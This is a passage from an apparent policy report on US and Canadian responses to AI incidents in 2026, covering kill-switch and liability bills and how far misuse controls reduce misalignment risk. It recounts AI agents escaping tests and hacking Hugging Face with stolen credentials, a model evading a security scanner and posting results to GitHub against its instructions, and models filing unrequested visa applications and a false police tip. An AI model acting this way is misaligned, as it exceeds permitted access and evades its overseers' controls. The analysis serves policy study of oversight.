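The reason for the withdrawal was narrow, but the government had set a broader precedent by making a company switch off its best models within hours. Kessler told the House committee that developers now knew his agency had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the executive order. This made the voluntary arrangement look less voluntary. OpenAI had already agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, after a government request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also describes that request.

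Export controls are nevertheless a poor tool for dealing with misalignment. They restrict foreigners' access, and this order caused a complete shutdown only because Anthropic could not distinguish foreign users from American ones. American staff could have kept running the models in a laboratory, and the Hugging Face break-in began in a laboratory less than a month later. The legal basis is also uncertain. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long held that remote access to software was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

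Some legislators wanted a more general system instead. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026), U.S. senators asked the administration to work with Congress on a legal framework for evaluating frontier models. They wanted rules that American companies and their customers could understand and that still let the government act quickly on genuine risks. Such a law could cover misalignment, although the senators' complaint was about unpredictable access.

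The purpose of the access measures therefore strongly supports the third link, since officials were thinking about hackers and foreign spies. The powers involved support it less strongly, because officials also established that the government could examine a model before release and obstruct its release, which is the kind of general power the opposing view relies on.

### More AI for defence

The mismatch claim rests partly on the prediction that attacks using AI will make governments want more AI. The June order supports this prediction. It gave agencies 30 days to make cyber defence a priority and to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It also told officials to expand AI-enabled defensive tools, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools (including covered frontier models where appropriate), and to look for grant money for detecting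 flaws with AI.

The senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wanted to go further. On 17 November they wrote to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House's AI task force, asking for a national effort against AI-enabled cyber threats. The letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), cites four recent developments:

- AI had found serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites.
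- Major US banks had found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts, and sometimes could not tell whether a customer had sent them.
- A series of cyberattacks in Japan had caused large data leaks.
- In a security test, a Chinese Qwen model had tried to connect to a server in China without permission.

The first and third of these are about flaws and attackers. The banks' agents and the Qwen model might have been following someone's instructions or acting without any. The senators acknowledged that the Qwen test did not establish deliberate malice.

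Their first priority was to use AI to find flaws, develop and test repairs, and block attacks. They proposed a "grand challenge" to show that AI could shorten the time between discovering a critical flaw and protecting against it. However, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that Clayton attributes recent outages at banks, technology companies and airlines to the rush to repair flaws that defenders had found with AI.

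The second priority was to secure the AI agents used for defence. The senators warned that these agents could exceed their instructions, gain unauthorised access or conceal what they had done. They asked for standards on secure testing environments, limits on agents' permissions, continuous monitoring and audits. This is the only response in the table that clearly addresses misaligned behaviour. It does so because of the plan to rely on AI for defence, since a government that gives agents access to its own networks has a practical reason to care whether they follow instructions.

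The letter could easily be read as evidence of diversion, because the same two senators had asked for much more on misalignment five weeks earlier, after the disclosures about models escaping from their tests. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they wanted federal sites to test whether models would escape their test environments or break rules autonomously in other ways. They also wanted standards for the places where companies develop, train and use advanced AI internally. By November they were proposing standards only for defensive agents and the environments where those agents operate.

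The senators' November letter seems more like an addition to their October letter than a replacement for it. They withdrew none of their October requests, which already included more AI in defence, and in November they insisted that the two priorities had to advance together. Both letters were requests, and Clayton had not commented on the second when Greig and Smalley wrote about it.

### Did these measures displace anything?

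A law can address the latest harm without taking anything away from work on alignment. The people it protects deserve protection in their own right, and legislators may have been planning the law anyway.

SB 243 illustrates the second possibility. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)* dates the bill to 30 January 2025, almost seven months before parents sued OpenAI over their son's death. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's early analysis of the bill already described a suicide protocol. The OpenAI lawsuit may have helped the bill pass, but it did not provide the main idea. The earlier lawsuit against Character.AI, which came three months before the bill, could have provided it.

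In Canada the shock seems to have changed an existing plan. The government had an older online harms bill to build on, but that bill had no separate system for chatbots. *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, a blog post by arcanistzed, attributes the addition of one partly to Tumbler Ridge and partly to wider concern about chatbots. The government would probably have had some kind of online safety bill without the shock, but the shock probably helped determine what went into the bill, as the third link predicts.

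A shock diverts effort from misalignment only if somebody would otherwise have spent the same time, money or political effort on it. This is hard to believe of the content laws. The Canadian bill is before the House of Commons heritage committee, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the US deepfake rule, and California's Office of Suicide Prevention will receive the chatbot reports. If these bodies weren't dealing with deepfakes and chatbots, they would probably be dealing with something else that had little to do with alignment.

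Diversion is more plausible in cybersecurity, because the government relies on some of the same specialists for hacking and misalignment. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main body for testing advanced models, spent part of June testing Fable's old and new safeguards against jailbreaks. Its staff could not use those hours to test whether models deceive their developers. If such specialists are scarce, each new hacking scare could delay work on misalignment.

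The scare could also bring in more specialists. In October Cantwell and Rounds asked for more resources and a wider mandate for the centre, though by then they were responding to escaped models as well as hacking. None of these cases shows an alignment measure losing votes, staff or money to a misuse measure. That is weak evidence against diversion, because officials rarely record proposals they never considered. But the June order did not stop NIST, the NSA and CISA, which all had roles in carrying it out, from taking up misalignment later. Four months after the order, and after the Hugging Face break-in, they published the federal guidance on control incidents.

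## What governments did after AI models acted on their own

OpenAI's models broke into another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to, and OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July 2026. If governments write policy for the kind of harm they have just seen, the break-in should have led to policy on misalignment. US politicians responded with bills, a hearing and a set of promises from AI companies. By early December Congress had passed none of the bills, and only two of the nine main measures dealt with a model's aims or training.

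### The kill switch bill

The first bill came two days after OpenAI's announcement, sponsored by Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users or shut it down completely. They would have 15 days to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security, which could order a shutdown or a milder step. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

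In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors justified the bill by citing both the break-in and the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, when the Commerce Department had to use an export law because it had no better tool. The bill was therefore a response to both a misalignment shock and a fear of misuse.

Lieu had prepared his bill before the break-in became public. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion and eight days before anyone outside the two companies could have known whose models were responsible. The break-in gave him an occasion to introduce the bill, but not the idea for it. This fits the observation that the policies passed after a crisis are often those that were already prepared.

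The bill comes close to defining misalignment. It covers a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues "a goal that is not a goal intended" by its developer or operator. It also covers a system that sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring system. These incidents count even if they hurt no one. The bill also covers unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

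However, the bill might not have covered the break-in itself. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers would surely argue that a hacking test with 898 tasks qualified.

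The bill's coverage limits cause a second problem. It covers a system only if the company sells access to it and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. OpenAI had never sold access to the research model that did most of the hacking. It did sell access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which did a small part, but that model was released in 2026 and so had no revenue in 2025. Read literally, the bill would exempt every new model until at least the January after its release. The department could fix this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule within 90 days and then every year.

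A power to order shutdowns would not have helped much in July. OpenAI could have stopped the test at any time, but it did not recognise its own models as the intruder until a week after they had finished the attack. The duty to report incidents would probably have been more useful, since it could have forced Anthropic to disclose its break-ins within 15 days of finding them, though those also happened during tests.

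Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that lawmakers' plans for kill switches leave it dangerously unclear who gives the order, what it shuts off and when it is justified. Lieu's bill gives the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It is vaguer about what can be shut off and when, requiring only that the action be proportionate to the incident.

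At the end of November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress begins in January. His chances may improve then, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

### A resignation in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, announced that he had quit. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed, including Evan Hubinger, who had argued years earlier that deceptive AIs might all turn on people at once.

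The resignation caused a more visible commotion in Congress than the break-in had, even though no AI system had done anything new and nobody was hurt. It was not a shock in the sense of an event that people attribute to AI. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members, mostly Democrats and a handful of Republicans, called for urgent action within three days. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican from Florida, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, proposed a bipartisan select committee.

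Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went furthest, announcing that he and Representative Greg Casar would propose a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The bill appeared on 23 September. It would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

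The alarm did not lead to agreement in Congress. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP news report, described divisions within the parties as well as between them. Some Democrats supported Sanders, while others wanted only tougher safety reviews or mandatory reporting. The House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign, and none of the bills looked close to becoming law. Responsibility for AI was also split among committees that seldom work together.

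The Republican leadership opposed moving quickly. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that an emergency session to regulate AI would lose the race to China. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) describes the same deadlock and quotes Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, as saying that Congress never does anything until it has "a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, listed other things Congress had failed to do, such as passing a budget, and asked why anyone expected it to manage AI.

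Some Democrats were not persuaded by Coxon either. One senior committee member told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of whoever makes them. The same lawmaker supported the idea of a select committee, because its members could learn about AI so that other committees' staff wouldn't have to.

### The Senate talks

The most likely route to a law was a bill that three senators had been negotiating since before Coxon resigned. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks immediately after the August recess (Whitford, 2026).

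Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic delayed the bill. The company wanted the bill to make developers publish information about the risks of their systems. It also objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions.

The resignation briefly gave the talks new energy. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Rozen (2026) described the bill in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that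 decision in court. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on some of the same risks.

Those provisions could cover a misaligned model, but Cruz wrote that the bill was about catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on his committee, wanted national laboratories to test whether models could enable sophisticated cyberattacks or help people develop biological or nuclear weapons. Both were describing misuse, seven weeks after the public had learned that AI models could attack a company on their own. Klobuchar spoke more broadly of testing models to make sure they are safe. In October, Cantwell also asked for tests of whether models would escape.

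This is some of the best evidence that a misalignment shock doesn't guarantee alignment policy. Senators who could have cited a misalignment incident still justified their bill with the dangers they had been discussing for years. A terrorist with a weapon is easier to explain to voters than a model that cheats on a test. Misuse may also be easier to legislate against, because a laboratory can check whether a model knows how to make a pathogen, but nobody has a reliable way to check a model's aims.

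On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Cruz said that he was frustrated and that any committee vote would now have to wait for the lame-duck session. The negotiators had still not published a text.

Cruz's committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, agreed more easily on content. It approved a bill on children's use of chatbots and sent it to the full Senate, according to its announcement, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The bill would require companies to turn on their most protective settings by default and make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing obscene material to minors or helping with suicide. The mismatch claim predicts this difference, but the content bill was also a much smaller step.

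### The hearing on rogue agents

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, took the break-in more seriously than most of his party. He opened an investigation of OpenAI over it in the second week of September, and on 30 September he held a hearing on the national security risks of attacks by AI agents. He invited Sam Altman, who declined. The subcommittee Hawley chairs covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, a sign that AI fits poorly into the committee system.

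Hawley argued that an AI agent is a product and that those who make it recklessly should pay for the damage. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), his planned bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies, and to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. By 1 October he had introduced the bill with Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026), but Congress hasn't passed it.

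Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard designed for human offenders. He recommended strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its system does even if the developer was careful, so a court would not have to examine what the developer knew. Under a recklessness standard, a court hearing a case like the July break-in would have to decide whether OpenAI had ignored a danger it knew about. It would look at the agents that reached the internet in May and the alert that staff dismissed in June.

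Either rule could affect how companies train their models, because a developer that expects to pay for its agents' break-ins has a reason to make them less willing to break in. But the developer might just contain its agents more tightly and buy insurance instead of improving their aims. The bill also covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to a model that quietly falsified safety research.

Senators also raised other subjects at the hearing. Ashley Moody, a Republican from Florida, raised AI-powered fraud and harm to children. Scott and Joni Ernst of Iowa spoke about the need to keep up with China. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, thought people increasingly understood that voluntary commitments were not enough.

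Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, made the proposal closest to alignment policy when he testified before Congress. He asked it to require evaluations while a model is being developed and used inside the company, and to make developers preserve their agents' written reasoning. Both measures would have helped in July, when the trouble started in training and the investigators relied heavily on such reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2020 had asked other researchers what a plausible warning shot would look like, also testified.

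### The White House accord and task force

Trump's position on AI risk shifted somewhat during September. On the 14th he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. On the 29th, the day before Hawley's hearing, he and Johnson met AI executives at the White House, and the administration announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The executives committed their companies to developing AI safely, with several layers of controls and audits. The accord was not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

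The White House's AI task force demanded immediate disclosure in October, after Anthropic reported the visa applications and the false police tip. The demand addressed a real weakness, since the police had heard about the tip so late. But a company can disclose only what it has noticed, and the demand would not have made anyone at Anthropic read the records of its January break-in sooner. By December, no new federal law backed the demand, and October's federal guidance on control incidents was voluntary.

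### How many measures deal with a model's aims

Two other bills count here because their sponsors promoted them after July. One is the FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, and as introduced it would stop states from adding new duties in these areas. It grew out of a June draft that predates the break-in. An AI safety group praised that draft for its focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control (Roll Call, 2026). In November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would keep stricter state laws, but no new text had followed by the end of the month.

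The other is Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's 2025 bill, which defines loss of control. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of the largest systems to take part before releasing anything. The programme would test for loss of control and for dangers as different as foreign adversaries weaponising a system and damage to civil liberties or the labour market.

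| Measure | Who is behind it | Main target | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Shutting a system down; reporting | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan | Reporting and audits | Introduced; revised text not published |
| Senate negotiations | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Containing a system by blocking its release | Stalled in late September without a published text |
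| Testing bill of 2025 | Hawley and Blumenthal | Aims, in part, through tests for loss of control | Not passed; sponsors asked for a vote in September |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar | Training, by limiting what companies may build | Introduced, not passed |
| Liability bill | Hawley and Murphy | Liability for hacking | Introduced, not passed |
| Industry accord | White House and AI companies | Containing systems through controls and audits | Signed; not legally binding |
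| Demand for disclosure | White House task force | Reporting | Made in October, with no new law behind it |
| Guidance on control incidents | NIST, NSA and CISA | Containing systems; reporting | Published; voluntary |

The two measures that deal with aims or training are the testing bill and the ban. Hawley and Blumenthal wrote the testing bill a year before the break-in. The ban, which Sanders and Casar wrote after it, would stop companies from building the most dangerous systems, but it doesn't require anyone to find out what an existing model is trying to do.

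Some of the other seven could also help with misalignment. Auditors might ask about a model's aims, and a shutdown stops a misaligned model as well as a faulty one. But containment and shutdown work only while the model can't get around them, and they don't change its aims. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns on the danger of superintelligence, supported the kill switch bill but said the risk of human extinction would need more work.

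The count also weakens the explanation that alignment policy was lacking only because earlier shocks were of the wrong kind. If that were the only obstacle, the events of July should have removed it, but most politicians still chose measures that work from outside the model, and Congress didn't pass even those. On 24 November VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that Washington still had no mechanism or urgency for bringing the right people together. They feared that politicians would panic and make bad policy if they waited for an attack on the power grid or the release of a pathogen.

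### July's effect and September's

The proposals divide fairly clearly by their sponsors' stated reasons. Lieu and Moran cited the break-in. Hawley investigated the break-in, and his liability bill covered the same sort of event. When he and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders in September for a vote on their testing bill, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt about the damage agents could do to computer systems. The proposals for a special session, a select committee and a ban came in the days after Coxon's warning.

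Each group of proposals reflected what had just alarmed its sponsors, as the third link would predict. Politicians who talked about the break-in wanted to switch agents off, test them or punish hacking. Those who reacted to a warning about extinction asked whether companies should build such systems at all. The break-in looked like a cyberattack and led to several measures against cyberattacks, even though misaligned models had carried it out.

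The dates don't settle what prompted Hawley's investigation, which he opened seven weeks after OpenAI's announcement but within days of the resignation. The August recess could explain the delay, and so could OpenAI's technical report, which came out on 26 August. Or the resignation may have persuaded him that people would pay attention. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) credits the September warnings with reviving two older bills, the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act.

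The resignation might also have had much less effect without the break-in. Researchers had warned about extinction for years, and most legislators had ignored them. By September OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken into real companies, so a warning from someone who had worked at both was harder to dismiss. Rozen's report attributes the pressure on Congress to both the rogue agents and the departing researchers. The break-in seems to have made the danger believable, and legislators learned from the warning how large it might be, but neither was enough to get a bill passed.

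### What the developers changed, and a comparison with Canada

AI companies can change how they train models without waiting for Congress. OpenAI's first promise, on 21 July, was to add stronger protections around future training and tests, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It also improved the software that scans its models' reasoning for misconduct. Anthropic searched its old test records and later revised its evaluations. Like the government's measures, these changes were mostly ways to contain models and notice what they do.

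The companies' leaders asked for more. Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, said within hours that they agreed. A slowdown would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but each company has a reason to wait for the others. VandeHei and Allen thought most leading developers would accept a slower pace and government oversight if their rivals did too, and that somebody in government would have to force them.

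Canada had access to the same news about OpenAI's models, but in November its government was still defending Bill C-34 as an answer to harmful content. Canada has less power than the United States over a company based in San Francisco, so it had less reason to write rules about what happens inside OpenAI's laboratories. Its politicians also had a closer and far deadlier event to respond to, the Tumbler Ridge shooting, where the issue was what a chatbot had said to a user.

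## How far misuse controls also reduce misalignment risk

A law against harmful users could also protect people from misaligned models, even if lawmakers didn't have such models in mind. The fourth link of the mismatch claim is that it would provide very little of this protection. Whether that is right depends heavily on the measure and, for most measures, on whether the misaligned model is already on sale or still inside the company that built it.

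### Nine measures compared

These entries are rough judgements based on how each measure works, because nobody has measured most of the effects.

| Measure | Misuse | Accidents | Misalignment in released models | Misalignment inside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters and refusals | Strong, although determined users find ways past them | Some: they block dangerous advice that a model gives by mistake | Some: they catch misconduct that resembles a forbidden request | Little: developers often switch filters off for research |
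| Identity checks and account bans | Some: they deter offenders and help police find them | None: honest customers have accidents too | Little: they show who launched an agent but don't restrain it | None: the developer is the user |
| Restricted access | Strong while few people have access | Some: the users are fewer and more expert | Some: fewer copies are at work | None: the developer always has access |
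| Security of model weights | Strong: a thief could strip out the safeguards | None: theft doesn't cause ordinary errors | Little: a model can do harm without leaving its servers | Some: it hinders a model that tries to copy itself out |
| Limits on open weights | Strong: nobody can recall a downloaded model | Some: a developer can repair a model that it hosts | Mixed: a developer can withdraw a hosted model, but outsiders can study an open one | None: the limits apply only to publication |
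| Testing before release | Strong for dangers that testers know about | Some: it finds common faults | Some, if the model behaves the same way outside the test | Little: the model may already have worked inside the company for months |
| Incident reporting | Some: other companies can block the same attack | Strong: repeated faults become visible | Some: it can reveal a pattern across companies | Some, if the duty covers unreleased models |
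| Licensing of large training runs | Some: a licence can require safeguards | Some: a licence can require safety engineering | Strong if the conditions cover a model's aims | Strong on the same condition, because a licence applies before the model exists |
| Authority to halt a system | Some: it stops a service but not stolen copies | Strong: it limits the damage | Strong while people can still stop the system | Strong if somebody notices the problem in time |

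Identity checks do little to reduce misalignment risk because an agent can act under someone else's name. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face with real users' credentials, so anyone checking those accounts would have found legitimate customers. Account bans can also hurt defenders. Hugging Face's Clem Delangue told Fortune (2026) that a company in the middle of an attack can't have its account flagged for examining malicious code.

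*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that someone who steals a model's weights is effectively in the position of its designers and can retrain it for any purpose. This is why weight security matters so much for misuse. The same security measures would hinder a model that tried to copy itself to an outside computer, but they would not limit what it did on the company's own machines.

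Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are less sure about open weights. Publishing a powerful model's weights lets more people misuse it and makes it harder to ensure that they deploy it safely. But it also helps independent researchers with little money work on alignment, and it keeps control of powerful AI from becoming highly concentrated. Defenders also have reason to want open models. Hugging Face had to use one to investigate its break-in, and now advises others to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own computers before an attack.

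The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) also objects to giving advanced AI only to a favoured few, and argues for narrow restrictions against specific, measurable risks. Policymakers who took this advice would probably end up with more misuse controls, because it is much easier to measure whether a model can help with a cyberattack than to measure its aims.

### Measures aimed at users and measures aimed at developers

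*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, separates misuse, where the user is the adversary, from misalignment, where the AI is. It draws the line there because the defences differ. Misuse controls filter requests, verify users' identities and restrict who has access. They are designed for a model that faithfully does what its user asks. If the model has unwanted aims, it can still cause harm when the user is honest and every check works perfectly.

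Some defences against misuse and misalignment have the same name but do different things. Shah and colleagues recommend access limits against both risks. A company limits who can use the model to guard against misuse, and limits what the model itself can reach to guard against misalignment, as it would with an employee it doesn't trust. In July 2026 OpenAI let very few people use its research model, but the model still managed to reach the internet.

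Monitoring carries over better, because software that looks for criminal users can also look for misbehaving agents, but it has to check more than single requests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that worked around a security scanner in a series of steps. Each step can look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence and can pause the work.

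Another way to prevent misuse is to keep the model from having a dangerous skill at all, which *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) distinguishes from keeping users away from the skill. This also reduces misalignment risk, because a model that can't design a pathogen can't do it for a terrorist or for itself. Unfortunately, Shah and colleagues report that removing a skill from a trained model has so far proved elusive and may do too much damage to the model's useful abilities.

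Measures aimed at the developer also apply whether a criminal or the model is at fault. A company that must report every serious break-in involving its model has to do so in either case, and a power to halt the model works in both. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a measure a "uniform improvement" if it reduces the risk of an AI takeover or of catastrophic misuse without increasing the other. Their candidates include outside risk assessments before release, clearer liability, compulsory safety cases and know-your-customer requirements. But a measure can qualify by preventing misuse without reducing misalignment risk, which is roughly what customer checks do.

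They also argue that many current alignment techniques make a model follow instructions more reliably, which plausibly makes it more useful to someone with terrible aims. A government that only funded more alignment research could therefore increase the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think rules and institutions usually avoid this trade-off, which is a reason to rely on them more.

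### Whether refusals improve a model's behaviour

Developers train refusals into the model itself, while a filter sits outside it. Refusal training might change how the model behaves in general, and *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) provides some evidence that it does.

Researchers had a Claude model write about 18,000 documents in which an AI follows the principles in Anthropic's constitution, its published statement of how Claude should behave. They also had it write a similar collection based on a handbook about careful work, with no ethical content. They then trained two small add-ons for another model, one on each collection, and subtracted the second from the first to remove whatever the two had in common. The documents contained no harmful requests or jailbreaks.

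The resulting add-on raised the rate at which the main test model resisted jailbreaks over long conversations by about 30 percentage points. It also improved the model's behaviour in tests of misalignment. In one set of tests, the model had simulated access to tools such as email and could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being shut down. The add-on almost eliminated these leaks.

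Training on a whole constitution is broader than a misuse control, so a method that Lowet and Kurzeja included for comparison is more relevant here. They measured how the model's internal activity differed between harmful requests that it refused and harmless ones that it answered, then pushed its activity towards refusal. This also reduced misaligned behaviour in a separate set of tests, although it worked less well than the add-on against leaks. The result is fairly direct evidence that a pure misuse control can also reduce misalignment.

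There are reasons not to expect too much from it. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and Lowet and Kurzeja acknowledge that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Both methods also raised the main model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. A model that refuses more often will do fewer bad things, but its developer will have trouble selling it.

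Refusals also help only when a request is harmful. OpenAI asked the internal model that evaded the scanner to find a faster way to train a small language model, and told it to post the results only on the company's Slack. But the instructions for the public benchmark said to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its test environment and then posted its results on GitHub. A filter for harmful requests would have had nothing to block, because the task itself was harmless.

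### Why rules that begin at release miss models in testing

Testing before release does little to reduce risk inside the laboratory, because AI companies use their best models internally long before they release them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, trace the problem to product law, which assumes that a company develops a product and then sells it, and that the danger begins with the sale. The models used internally often have fewer safeguards than the public versions, and may be able to change the company's code or start training runs, which no customer could do.

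When a rule starts to apply can matter more than which risk its sponsors had in mind. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill, which Kwon and Casper examined, would forbid companies to deploy a model that hadn't complied, but it defines deployment as giving someone outside the company access. The ban would therefore never apply to a model kept inside the company, though officials could still ask for the model's code and weights if they knew it existed. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking in July, so the bill would have done very little to constrain it, even though it was written partly to deal with misalignment.

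California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, frontier AI laws signed in 2025, go further. Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight, and must send the state a confidential summary every quarter. They must also review their assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, a term neither law defines. The states don't receive the underlying test results and have no independent way to check the summaries.

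The law is less clear in the European Union. Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers most internal use, because it applies when a company puts a system into service for its own use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats this as an open question. Even if the act does apply, developers must give regulators a detailed report on a model only when they put it on the market. But developers who have signed the EU's code of practice must report serious incidents at any stage of a model's life.

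A single check before internal use wouldn't be enough either, because a company can change an internal model every day. A model might pass an assessment in January, and by March the company may have retrained it on its own code and connected it to several other systems, without any one change being large enough to require a new assessment. A licence that officials grant once, at the start of a training run, has the same problem. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where inspectors work on site with live monitoring data.

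Better tests would still be useful for both risks. Uuk and colleagues note that some of the abilities relevant to loss of control, such as persuasion and autonomous replication, also matter for misuse, so a government that funds tests for them learns about both. But OpenAI's internal model did things that none of the company's existing tests had revealed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and let staff use the model again. It could do this because it was monitoring the model in use, and testing before release can't replace that monitoring.

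### The July 2026 break-in as a test case

OpenAI had turned off its hacking filters for the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. In its technical report, OpenAI says its production guardrails would have flagged the agents' conduct as unsafe. If so, safeguards built mainly to stop criminals could have caught a misaligned model.

But OpenAI's finding combines several kinds of guardrail. Its hacking filters would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. A second model, the reviewer, checks risky actions before an agent takes them and can block them or ask the user. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried. Standing instructions tell OpenAI's coding agents to stay within bounds, and these contributed to the more than 100-fold fall in attempts to compromise outside systems.

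Of these, only the hacking filters are misuse controls. They would have flagged the agents for hacking, but OpenAI had asked the agents to hack. The filters would presumably also have flagged an obedient agent that attacked only the test's own target software. The reviewer and the standing instructions come closer to detecting or preventing disobedience, and they check or guide the AI instead of the customer.

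Misuse controls still reduce some misalignment risk. METR did not assess the safeguards, but thought it likely that the filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. A misuse filter can stop a misaligned model that attempts something a criminal might attempt. It is much less likely to stop a model that falsifies safety research or files visa applications nobody wanted, because those actions look like ordinary work.

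Such filters are also difficult to use during a hacking test, which is where this incident began. Filters that blocked hacking would have spoiled OpenAI's measurement of its models' abilities. The company could have set them to raise alarms without blocking anything, but they would probably have raised alarms constantly. Testing for dangerous abilities, which is itself a misuse control, therefore required the company to switch off another misuse control.

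Refusal training did not prevent the attack either. METR believes that neither of the models involved was a "helpful-only" version, which a developer builds to comply with any request. Hundreds of agents took part despite any reluctance the models had learned in training.

When METR later used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the agents' records, the hacking filters caused problems until OpenAI provided access without them. METR calls that access crucial. Without the developer's help, an outside investigator might have been unable to use the model for this work.

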